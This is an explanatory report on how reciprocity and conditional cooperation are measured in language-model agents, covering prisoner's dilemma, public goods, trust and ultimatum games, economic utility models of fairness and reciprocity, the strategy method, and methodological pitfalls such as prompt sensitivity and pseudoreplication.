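# Measuring reciprocity and conditional cooperation in AI agents

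## The games, the terms and the measurement problem

Reciprocity is the willingness to bear a cost to return another party's cooperation or retaliate against its defection. Experimental economists measure it in people with small games played for money, and evolutionary game theorists study when it can survive among competitors who lack it. Researchers now use the same games to test AI agents, most of them built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. An agent that trades, negotiates or shares work with other agents will meet some that cooperate and some that don't, and a reciprocal agent will treat them differently.

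The difficulty lies in recognising one. Suppose two agents play a game over several rounds, and in each round either can help the other at a small cost to itself. In round four the partner helps. In round five the agent helps. Reciprocity would explain this, but so would a good deal else:

1. Reciprocity. The agent helped because the partner had helped, and would otherwise have held back.
2. Unconditional altruism. The agent helps everyone, and the partner's conduct made no difference.
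3. Imitation. The agent repeated the partner's last move without regard to its effect on anyone.
4. Persistence. The agent repeated its own last move. It had helped in round four as well.
5. Confusion about the payoffs. The agent took helping to be the move that earned it the most.
6. Self-interest with an eye to later rounds. The agent helped in round five to get help in round six, and will stop when no rounds remain.

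A second observation narrows the list of explanations. If the partner refuses in round seven and the agent, which had been helping until then, refuses in round eight, neither altruism nor persistence can fully explain the agent's behavior. Imitation remains possible, and so does self-interest, since refusing now may teach the partner to cooperate later. Some forms of confusion also remain possible. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the game rewards players for matching each other will match its partner's refusal.

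These rival explanations are plausible. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the choices of all five language models it tested depended more on their own previous move than on the partner's. The margin was modest for Claude and much larger for the others. The partner's move still had the effect that reciprocity predicts in four of the models, but it had the opposite effect in Qwen. The best evidence for self-interest comes from studies of people. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) built a repeated game to separate altruism, repayment of past kindness and investment in future kindness. Their subjects' sacrifices mostly fitted investment in future kindness.

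### Pattern and motive

Conditional cooperation is a pattern of behaviour in which someone cooperates more when others cooperate more, whatever the motive. Reciprocity is one motive, or decision rule, that can produce this pattern. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) made a similar distinction. They defined conditional cooperators as people who would contribute more to a common project the more others contributed, and allowed that this might be a motivation of its own or might follow from altruism, the pleasure of giving, a dislike of unequal outcomes, or reciprocity.

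Reciprocity has two forms. Positive reciprocity means giving something up to benefit someone because they acted kindly. Negative reciprocity means giving something up to harm someone, or withholding help, because they acted unkindly. An agent could easily have one without the other.

The word "motive", applied to a language model, need not imply feelings. Calling an agent reciprocal can be read as a claim about what its choice depends on. If the partner acts differently while the payoffs, the agent's own past moves and its prospects in later rounds stay the same, a reciprocal agent changes its choice to help or harm the partner, even though it earns less by doing so. An experiment can test this, at least in principle, though most of the difficulty is in holding the other factors fixed.

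Economists often use "reciprocity" for the forward-looking behaviour too. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, follow the economist Joel Sobel in calling it instrumental reciprocity, in which a player gives up short-term gains to keep a good reputation and earn more in the long run. They contrast it with intrinsic reciprocity, a willingness to give up material payoff to reward a kind act or punish a mean one. In this report, "reciprocity" without an adjective means the intrinsic kind.

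Other disciplines add further uses. In *What is reciprocity?*, Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2023) collected 34 reciprocity terms and asked 85 experts on cooperation, from biology, anthropology, economics, sociology and psychology, whether 30 of the definitions described reciprocity. The experts found the word useful but agreed rather little on what it covered. They largely agreed that it excludes unconditional transfers, which are made with no expectation of repayment. "Negative reciprocity" fell into that unconditional group, which may surprise economists, because in anthropology the phrase also means taking without giving anything back. Readers who move between these fields therefore have to check how each source defines its terms.

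### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) contains a typical version for language models, with these payoffs (the agent's first, the partner's second):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

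If the partner cooperates, defecting earns the agent 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. The agent therefore earns more by defecting either way, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Any payoffs with the same ranking create the same dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes this ranking as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Many authors also require R (here 3) to be at least the average of T and S (here 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

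Whether the game can measure reciprocity depends on when the players move. In the simultaneous version, played once, neither player has seen the other act, so there is nothing to reciprocate. A player who cooperates can at most be responding to a guess about the other's move. In the sequential version, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Defecting still earns the second player more after either move, so one who defects after defection but cooperates after cooperation gives up 2 points in response to the first player's cooperation. If the game is played only once, the second player can't recover those points in a later round.

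In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so self-interest can be a reason to cooperate. But if both know which round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. People seldom play this way. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. If the players don't know when the game will end, the backward argument doesn't apply, and steady cooperation can be the best policy for two entirely selfish players who each threaten to defect if the other does.

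The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Fischbacher and colleagues gave each of four people 20 tokens to keep or to put into a shared project, with this payoff:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A token kept is worth 1 to its owner. A token contributed is worth 0.4 to its owner, and 0.4 to each of the other three, so 1.6 to the group. The contributor loses 0.6 on every token, whatever the others do. One member's payoffs at the extremes look like this:

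| | Other three give nothing | Other three give 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Member gives nothing | 20 | 44 |
| Member gives 20 | 8 | 32 |

In both columns, a member who gives nothing earns 12 tokens more than one who gives everything. But members earn 32 tokens each (128 in total) when all give everything, and only 20 each (80 in total) when all give nothing. The payoffs 44, 32, 20 and 8 are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger game also allows partial contributions, such as 7 or 13 tokens, so an experimenter can see how closely contributions follow those of others.

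In three further games, the players have unequal roles. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, often 100 dollars, and the other receives the rest. The recipient has done nothing, so a gift cannot be reciprocity. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Rejecting 20 dollars out of 100 costs the responder 20 dollars and the proposer 80, so rejection may be negative reciprocity.

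Comparing the ultimatum and dictator games shows why one game is rarely enough to identify a player's motive. A generous ultimatum offer may come from fairness or from fear of rejection. In the dictator game the recipient can't reject the offer, so only fairness applies. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran both games with paid subjects in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* and found significantly different outcomes, so fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers.

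The trust game, also called the investment game, gives the second player something to reciprocate. A sender with an endowment passes on an amount x, the experimenter multiplies it by m, and the responder returns an amount y. The sender ends with their endowment − x + y, and the responder ends with their own endowment + mx − y. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the original experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, in which both players started with 10 dollars and m was 3. Selfish responders return nothing, and selfish senders who foresee this send nothing. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something, and the average across all 32 was 5.16 dollars. Among the 28 responders whose sender had passed on more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or less and 12 returned more than the sender had sent. Those last 12 look reciprocal, though some of them might have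 given money even to a stranger who had sent them nothing.

Johnsen and Kvaløy used a two-period trust game to test how much of such behaviour depends on expecting to meet again. Some of their 196 subjects knew from the start that they would play the same partners twice, while the others learned of the second period only after the first. Those who expected to meet again trusted more and returned more in the first period. In the second period, senders in this group lost an average of 22% on what they sent, while senders in the surprise group gained 28%. A good return in the first period was therefore weaker evidence of a reciprocal partner when both players knew they would meet again.

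### A language model as a subject

An experimenter runs any of these games on a language model by writing the rules as a prompt, the text the model responds to. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole public goods game in only a few sentences: there are three other players, the endowment is 20 dollars, the payoff is what the player keeps plus half of all contributions, and the reply must be a single integer. A program then reads the number from the reply and computes the payoffs.

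Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used a longer prompt. The system message, the standing instruction that comes before the conversation, described the model as a helpful assistant. The rules followed, with a worked example and a request to put the answer in double square brackets. The team discarded replies in which the model refused to play, ignored the format or named an amount outside the range, and continued until it had 100 valid answers per game. Of the twelve earlier published studies the team reviewed, only four reported how many answers they had discarded.

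Small choices in such prompts can reintroduce rival explanations. Wang and colleagues analysed only the first decision in their public goods game, but the prompt announced three rounds, so an agent might have contributed to encourage others to contribute in the other two. To rule this out, Fischbacher and colleagues had their subjects play only once and told them so. They also set ten control questions on the payoffs, which all 44 subjects answered correctly. Nearly all the language-model studies in Wang and colleagues' review included neither worked examples nor comprehension questions, presumably because the games seemed easy.

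In a repeated game, a language model's only record of earlier rounds is normally what the experimenter's program writes into the next prompt. The partner's last move therefore appears as a word in the prompt, and repeating that word is about the simplest thing a text predictor could do, so imitation is weaker evidence of reciprocity in a model than in a person. The format of the history may also affect the results, so *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* keeps the payoffs fixed over ten rounds and varies how the prompt presents the memory, the instructions and the player's persona.

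*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a specification, meaning its role, instructions, memory and any tools. It tested ten models on reconstructions of twelve classic human studies, and changing the specification greatly affected how well the agents matched people. A finding that some model "is reciprocal" therefore applies only to the model under the specification tested.

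Another problem is that the money is hypothetical. Reciprocity requires a cost, but a model that gives up 20 dollars in a prompt gives up only a number in a text. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can only describe payment to a model, and that a model may have no intrinsic utility for the payment to affect. Payment can matter even with people. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate their ultimatum results when they paid the players, but not when they didn't. For a language model, "at a cost to itself" has to mean that the agent chose the option with the lower stated payoff for itself. Such choices are enough to describe a decision rule, but they don't show whether the rule would hold if the agent had something real to lose, such as a budget it needs for its task.

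### One hundred samples and one hundred people

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an experimenter can ask the same question 100 times and get a spread of answers. These are closer to the answers of one participant asked 100 times, with no memory of the earlier times, than to the answers of 100 different participants.

If 50 of 100 people cooperate, about half of the people in such a population would cooperate in that situation. The same result from 100 samples of one model means that the model cooperates about half the time under that prompt, not that it contains separate groups of cooperators and free riders.

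The spread of choices also differs between people and models. Wang and colleagues computed the standard deviation of choices across five decisions, as a share of the possible range. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for a small Llama model, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave away exactly 50 dollars in every run of the dictator game, and as ultimatum responder it was willing to accept 1 dollar in every run. This looks consistently generous, with no sign of negative reciprocity, but because the choices never varied, the hundredth run added almost no information beyond the first ten.

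Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls the mistake pseudoreplication: treating dependent observations as independent ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 completions analysed as 1,000 participants, with confidence intervals that come out far too narrow. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a researcher samples k models n times each and averages the results. If B is the variance between models and W the variance among repeated answers from one model, the variance of the average is

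B/k + W/(kn)

More samples shrink only the second term. With a single model, k is 1, so the uncertainty about models in general never falls below B, however large n is. The same holds for prompts, because a thousand answers to one wording don't show how the model would answer another.

Repeated sampling is still useful for measuring how one agent behaves under one prompt. 100 samples are enough to do that well, and a company about to deploy that agent may need to know little else. Claims about language models in general require testing many models, and claims about a model's disposition require testing it with many prompts. Pooling models does not make them equivalent to a human population, however. Liu and colleagues found that their agents' behaviour clustered at the extremes, while human behaviour clusters around a middle, and that simple mixtures of several models did not reliably bring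 the results closer to those of people.

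## What theories of reciprocity predict

Economists make a motive testable by writing it as a utility function, a formula that scores each possible result of a game for a player. The player then picks the option with the highest score. A selfish player's score is its own payoff. Theories of other motives add to this formula, and they fall into two families based on what they add. In outcome-based theories, a player also cares how much the partner ends up with. In intention-based theories, a player also cares what the partner did and what the partner could have done instead. Only intention-based theories contain reciprocity in the intrinsic sense, but outcome-based theories often predict the same choices.

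### When only the outcome counts

The best-known outcome-based theory dates from 1999. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, argued that if some people care about equity, this could explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining. For two players, their utility function is

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

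"Own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs. The first "max" is how far the player is behind, if at all, and the second is how far the player is ahead. The player loses α units of utility for each point behind and β units for each point ahead. α is often called envy, and β is often called guilt.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered 20 dollars out of 100. The proposer would get 80, so the gap is 60. With α = 0.5, accepting scores 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and scores 0, so the responder rejects. The same responder would also reject an 80–20 split produced by a coin toss, so the rejection is not retaliation, though it looks like it. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's 2000 model, in which players also dislike unequal payoffs, has the same property.

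### When the act counts

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, started from the idea that people help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. He therefore needed a measure of help. In his theory a player's kindness is

f = (other − fair) / (highest − lowest)

"Other" is the payoff the player's choice gives the partner, and "highest" and "lowest" are the most and the least the player could have given. "Fair" is the midpoint of that range, after discarding options that hurt someone and benefit nobody. If the player cannot affect the partner's payoff, f is 0.

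In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator can give the partner 3 or 0. The fair payoff is 1.5. Cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5, and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. Rabin's utility function is

U = own + g × (1 + f)

where g is the partner's kindness, as the player perceives it. If g is positive, being kind raises the player's utility. If g is negative, being unkind does.

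If both players expect cooperation, g is 0.5. Cooperating scores 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 and defecting scores 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.25, so the player defects. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, cooperating scores 1.05 and defecting scores 0.75, so the player cooperates. Rabin wanted this result because he thought people give up less for fairness when fairness costs more. If both players expect defection, each sees the other as unkind and both defect, whatever the size of the payoffs.

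Rabin also considered a partner who is forced to cooperate. This partner's kindness is zero, so the player feels no gratitude and defects.

His theory runs into trouble when one player moves first. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, pointed out that it allows an equilibrium in which the second mover would cooperate even after defection. The first mover cooperates in that equilibrium, so nothing ever tests the second mover's implausible plan. They fixed this by making players revise their view of the partner's kindness as the game unfolds. They also measured kindness in points, as the difference between what a player gives and the fair payoff:

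U = own + Y × (kindness given) × (kindness received)

Y is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity, and a selfish player has a Y of 0. In *Modelling Kindness* (2018), the same two economists revised the definition of kindness to remove a flaw that Isoni and Sugden had found.

In both theories, how kind an action is depends only on the intentions behind it. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, let outcomes count as well. They asked 111 students in Zurich to rate, from −100 to +100, how kind it would be of someone dividing 10 francs to give them only 2. The average was −71.9 when the divider could have chosen any whole-franc split, and −31.5 when the divider had no alternative. The two ratings should have been about equal if only outcomes mattered, and the second should have been near zero if only intentions did.

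In their model, kindness is therefore the payoff gap multiplied by an intention factor. In the simpler version, the factor is 1 if a kind partner could have been less kind, or an unkind partner could have been kinder. Otherwise it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Someone with an ε of 1 cares only about outcomes, and someone with an ε of 0 ignores any outcome the partner could not avoid. The model predicts that a responder with an ε of 0.2 and a fairly strong taste for reciprocity (2 on their scale) has a 21% chance of accepting a fifth of the money if the proposer chose that split, and is certain to accept it if the split was random.

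### One formula with a term for misbehaviour

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote a simpler formula that covers both families. The player's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = w × other + (1 − w) × own, where w = ρr + σs + θq

The letters r, s and q are switches that describe the situation:

- r is 1 if the player is ahead of the partner, and otherwise 0.
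- s is 1 if the player is behind, and otherwise 0.
- q is −1 if the partner has misbehaved, and otherwise 0.

The player's weight on the partner's payoff is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind, and it falls by θ after the partner misbehaves. Setting ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0 gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula exactly. A competitive player, who wants to be ahead, has σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0. A player with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences has ρ ≥ σ > 0, and so likes every gain to either side but gives more weight to whoever has less. Reciprocity enters only through θ, as a response to misbehaviour. The formula has no matching term for an especially kind partner, which matters if rewarding and punishing are separate dispositions.

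### A second mover's two decisions

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, the second mover chooses after seeing what the first mover did. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover can cooperate (3 for each player) or defect (5 for itself, 0 for the first mover). If the first mover defected, the second mover can cooperate (0 for itself, 5 for the first mover) or defect (1 for each player). The table gives the scores for four kinds of agent.

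| Agent | Formula | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own | C scores 3, D scores 5: **defects** | C scores 0, D scores 1: **defects** |
| Altruist | own + 0.8 × other | C scores 5.4, D scores 5: **cooperates** | C scores 4, D scores 1.8: **cooperates** |
| Inequality-averse | Fehr–Schmidt, α = 0.5, β = 0.6 | C scores 3, D scores 2: **cooperates** | C scores −2.5, D scores 1: **defects** |
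| Reciprocal | Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger, Y = 1 | C scores 4.5, D scores 3.5: **cooperates** | C scores −2, D scores 3: **defects** |

Suppose the partner expects the reciprocal agent to return cooperation and to answer defection with defection. The partner then gives the agent 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The fair payoff is 2, so the partner's kindness is +1 if it cooperates. The agent can then give the partner 3 or 0, so its own kindness is +1.5 if it cooperates and −1.5 if it defects. Cooperating scores 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and defecting scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the partner defects, its kindness is −1. The agent can then give the partner 5 or 1, so its own kindness is +2 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects. Cooperating scores 0 − 2 = −2, and defecting scores 1 + 2 = 3.

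The game separates the altruist from the reciprocal agent, for reasons Rabin explained in general terms. Answering cooperation with cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3. Answering defection with cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4. An altruist who will give up 2 points so that the partner gains 3 will also give up 1 so that the partner gains 4. A weaker altruist, who puts a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8 on the partner's payoff, even defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection.

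The inequality-averse agent dislikes being 5 points ahead or behind, and the reciprocal agent responds to how it was treated, but both make the same choices in this game, so repeating it cannot distinguish them. An agent that copies its partner's move also makes the same choices. A second mover that always defects is not necessarily selfish, because an inequality-averse agent with β below 0.4 or a reciprocal agent with Y below 1/3 would also always defect.

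Charness and Rabin's formula has the same problem. After defection, their agent cooperates only if σ − θ is greater than 0.2. An agent that never cared about a partner who was ahead (σ = 0, θ = 0) therefore acts the same after defection as one that did care and stopped when the partner defected (σ = 0.3, θ = 0.3). To separate σ from θ, an experimenter must also offer the agent the same two payoff pairs when the partner has done nothing.

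### Breaking the tie

Experiments can test whether a partner's intentions matter by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing what the partner did or could have done. Falk and Fischbacher cite an experiment in which a proposer offered to keep 8 and give the responder 2. When the proposer's only alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the offer. When the only alternative was to keep 2 and give 8, 27% rejected it. Outcome-based theories predict the same rejection rate in both cases, since the responder compares the same payoffs. Other experiments remove the partner's intention altogether.

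Charness and Rabin varied the partner's options across 29 games with 467 participants. Their results count against inequality aversion as a general explanation. In one choice with no prior move by the partner, about half the participants gave up 25 units to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750, even though this left them with less than the other person. A player with any envy would never do this. In another, participants could take 200 while the other person got 800, or leave both with nothing, and all 36 took the 200. The reciprocity in the results was mainly negative. People who would otherwise have sacrificed for a partner stopped doing so when that partner had refused to sacrifice for fairness. Charness and Rabin found little sign that kindness made people more generous.

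*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory more directly, by also asking players what they believed about each other. Second movers in a sequential prisoner's dilemma behaved as the theory predicts, but inequality aversion makes the same predictions for them, which weakens the support for the theory. About 80% of first movers chose what was best for their own payoff, what the theory predicts, or both. Almost all the others were kinder than the theory can explain.

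### Estimating preferences from choices

Real players are inconsistent, so researchers who estimate these parameters usually allow for noise. A common rule is

P(option) = exp(U/λ) / (sum of exp(U/λ) over all options)

where P is the probability of choosing an option and λ is the amount of noise. With λ near zero the player almost always takes the best option, and with a very large λ it chooses nearly at random. The researcher then searches for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

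A single game can't separate β from λ. Suppose an inequality-averse second mover returns cooperation 90% of the time in the example above. A β of 0.84 with λ = 1 and a β of 0.62 with λ = 0.5 both fit this rate exactly. Varying the payoffs helps because, in standard prisoner's dilemma notation, a noiseless player returns cooperation only if β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), and this threshold changes with the payoffs.

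In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues applied the method to language models. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs, and compared the models with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. OpenAI's GPT-4o played each version 50 times, with no memory of its other plays. Each time, it gave its choice at every decision point and its prediction of what others would do.

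Their utility function has Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, plus a weight κ for what they call Kantian morality. A player with a higher κ gives more weight to the payoff it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy. The function has no term for reciprocity.

GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people, and cooperated after defection 2% of the time, compared with 6%. Payoffs affected people's behavior much more than GPT-4o's. 15% of people returned cooperation in the version where doing so requires a β above 0.56 (both thresholds here are calculated without κ), and 50% did in the version where 0.08 is enough. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 90% to 98%. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game and accepted every ultimatum offer, as selfish players would.

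The team then tried to give GPT-4o chosen preferences. Describing them in the prompt worked poorly. GPT-4o told to be purely self-interested still returned cooperation every time, and it cooperated after 34% of defections. So the team turned to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They wrote 400 examples for each of two agents, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with worked reasoning and the best answer under the chosen utility function. The "rational" agent's function counted only its own payoff. The "moral" agent's function had κ = 0.5. Neither had any envy or guilt. The team then estimated the parameters again from the new agents' choices:

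| | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (envy) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| β (guilt) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| κ (Kantian weight) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| λ (noise) | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 2.41 |

Fine-tuning changed behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rational agent never cooperated as second mover. The change carried over to a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the rational and moral agents both set lower prices than GPT-4o, though each pairing had only three runs.

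The trained agents did not match their labels exactly. The rational agent returned money in 55% of trust games, where a selfish player returns nothing. Its estimated β and κ should both have been zero but were not, and the moral agent's β should have been zero but was 0.44. Some of GPT-4o's original tendencies may have survived the training, or the estimation may be attributing behaviour to the wrong parameter. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act much as it does. They present all the estimates as compact descriptions of behaviour, not as the models' true preferences.

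The estimates have a more basic limit for reciprocity because the function has no reciprocity term, so any reciprocity behind GPT-4o's answers in the prisoner's dilemma would probably appear as guilt. Those answers fit both the inequality-averse and the reciprocal agent in the worked example. The moral agent's behavior suggests a further possible explanation, since it cooperated after 89% of cooperative moves and 6% of defections even though the function that generated its training examples contained neither reciprocity nor inequality aversion.

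GPT-4o's pattern also depended on the prompt. The estimates come from instructions the team adapted for a language model, under which GPT-4o cooperated after defection 2% of the time. With the original instructions, written for people, it did so 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues call the two sets of results qualitatively similar, since GPT-4o is very cooperative in both. But by the logic of the worked example, GPT-4o might be reciprocal under the adapted prompt and is an altruist under the original one.

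## Eliciting a contribution schedule: the strategy method and direct response

A second mover in the prisoner's dilemma can face only two situations, so two answers describe its whole rule. In the public goods game, the others can give many different amounts, so the rule becomes a contribution schedule, a list with one contribution for each amount they might give. The usual way to collect this schedule comes from the 2001 experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues.

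### Two decisions and a die

Their 44 participants in Zurich played the 20-token game in groups of four. Each made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had decided.

The first was the unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20. This is the decision players normally make in a public goods game, and participants gave 6.7 tokens on average. For the second, each participant filled in a table of 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution by the other three, rounded to a whole token. In the row for 0, for example, they wrote what they would give if the others gave nothing.

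People might fill in a table of 21 hypothetical cases carelessly, or write whatever looks good, so the experimenters made the table affect actual contributions. After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die. The group member whose number came up contributed according to their table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts.

In an example from the 2001 paper, the four members' unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die picks the fourth member. The other three gave 6 on average, and the fourth member had written 5 in the row for 6. The total is therefore 23 tokens, which returns 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 to each member:

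| Member | Unconditional contribution | Actual contribution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 21.2 |
| 4 (table counts) | 10 | 5 | 24.2 |

Nobody knew in advance whose table would count, so both decisions could cost participants real money. Each token contributed reduced the contributor's own payoff by 0.6, whichever row applied, so a selfish participant should enter zero in all 21 rows. Because the group played only once, nobody could gain by writing a rising schedule to encourage the others.

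### Taking beliefs out of the decision

In the ordinary game, players contribute without seeing what the others give, so a contribution depends on both the player's schedule and the player's guess about the others. Suppose two people with different rules each contribute 4 tokens. One always gives 4, while the other matches the group and expects it to give 4. Two people with the same rule may also contribute different amounts, such as 4 and 16, because one expects the others to give less.

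Each row of the table states what the others give, so people don't have to guess. If two people fill it in differently, the difference comes from their rules. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, measured schedules and beliefs separately and used both to explain why cooperation changes with the size of the group and the return on contributions.

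The table gives only the average of the others' contributions, so a participant who would respond differently to three contributions of 10 than to contributions of 0, 10 and 20 cannot say so. A rising schedule also doesn't establish that the participant is motivated by reciprocity, since a dislike of unequal payoffs or copying the number in each row could also produce one.

### Deciding before or after the other player moves

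Fischbacher and colleagues adapted the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Brandts and Charness (2011) recount in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that in Selten's longer version, participants first played the game to get to know it. They then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later users have kept only the written strategy, with a decision for each possible situation.

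The alternative is the direct-response method, in which a player learns what the other player did and makes one decision. This is closer to life outside the laboratory but can produce far fewer observations. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the first mover could either end the game or pass the decision to a responder. Only 5 of 66 first movers passed it on, so direct response would have yielded five responder decisions instead of the 66 collected with the strategy method.

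Brandts and Charness gathered 29 comparisons of the two methods, covering bargaining, trust games, auctions, markets and social dilemmas:

| Decisions each player made in advance | No difference | Mixed results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Three or more | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| All comparisons | 16 | 9 | 4 |

The second row is mildly reassuring for a table of 21 decisions, although the difference between the rows is only marginally significant and the studies differed in many other ways. One of the 16 comparisons in which the methods agreed used the public goods game, with ten rounds under each method. Average contributions were almost identical under the two methods, and most people contributed within 2 tokens of what their own table specified in at least seven of ten rounds.

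Punishment is the exception, with all five relevant studies finding more punishment or rejection under direct response than under the strategy method. In one, when punishing was cheap, 42% of players punished a selfish move they had seen, and none did when they had to decide in advance. In another, the punishment rate after a deceptive message was 56% under direct response and 28% under the strategy method. If the method made no difference, the chance of all five studies pointing this way would be 1 in 32. The results for rewarding and cooperating were less consistent, with four of six studies finding no difference.

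A schedule probably understates people's negative reciprocity more than their positive reciprocity. Brandts and Charness sorted comparisons of the two methods by whether the game involved emotions and found no clear pattern, which doesn't support the popular explanation that people don't get angry at a hypothetical insult.

Direct response need not waste data when the subject is a language model, because the experimenter can write any move into the prompt and present it as the partner's. Doing this to people would mean lying to them, which experimental economists forbid. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used the technique in the ultimatum game, where the same model plays both roles and may never make itself a low offer. Responders faced nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. In a second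 version, rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points, so it earned more by rejecting any offer below 40. Testing each offer separately revealed differences between models that an overall rejection rate would have hidden. Of the twelve models in the study, only the one trained for reasoning put its acceptance threshold where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold in either version.

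### Comparing people's tables with their play

If schedules describe stable rules, they should predict what the same people do in an ordinary game. *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia, 2012) tested this by having each participant use both methods. People classified as conditional cooperators from their schedules also cooperated conditionally in the ordinary game, and those classified as free riders contributed less than everyone else. Most of the inconsistencies came early in the repeated game, when people had strategic reasons to contribute more.

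The levels matched less well, with conditional cooperators in the same experiment giving more in play than their tables predicted from their beliefs. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, tried to explain this by having 1,088 people from a German survey panel play a two-person game. Each player had 10 euros and could transfer any part of it to the other, and the experimenters doubled each transfer. Participants first stated how much they expected the other person to transfer, then chose their own transfer, then filled in a table of how much they would transfer in response to each whole-euro amount from 0 to 10. Columbus and Böhm looked up the row that matched each person's expectation.

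That row predicted an average transfer of 4.72 euros, but people had transferred 5.94. The free riders' choices barely differed between the methods. Among conditional cooperators the gap was 1.24 euros, and it came from those who expected the other person to transfer between 2 and 5 euros. People with higher expectations transferred about the amounts in their tables.

Columbus and Böhm suspected that the two methods bring different social norms to mind. Someone who simply has to choose a transfer may think it decent to give half, while someone looking at a row that reads "the other transfers 2" may think it decent to match that amount. In a second experiment, they asked people to rate how appropriate each transfer would be, and paid them for giving the rating that most others gave, so that the answers would reflect a shared norm. The analysis covered 148 people who expected transfers of half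 or less. They rated 5 euros as the most appropriate transfer in the simultaneous game, but in the table they rated matching the other person's transfer as most appropriate at every level from 0 to 5.

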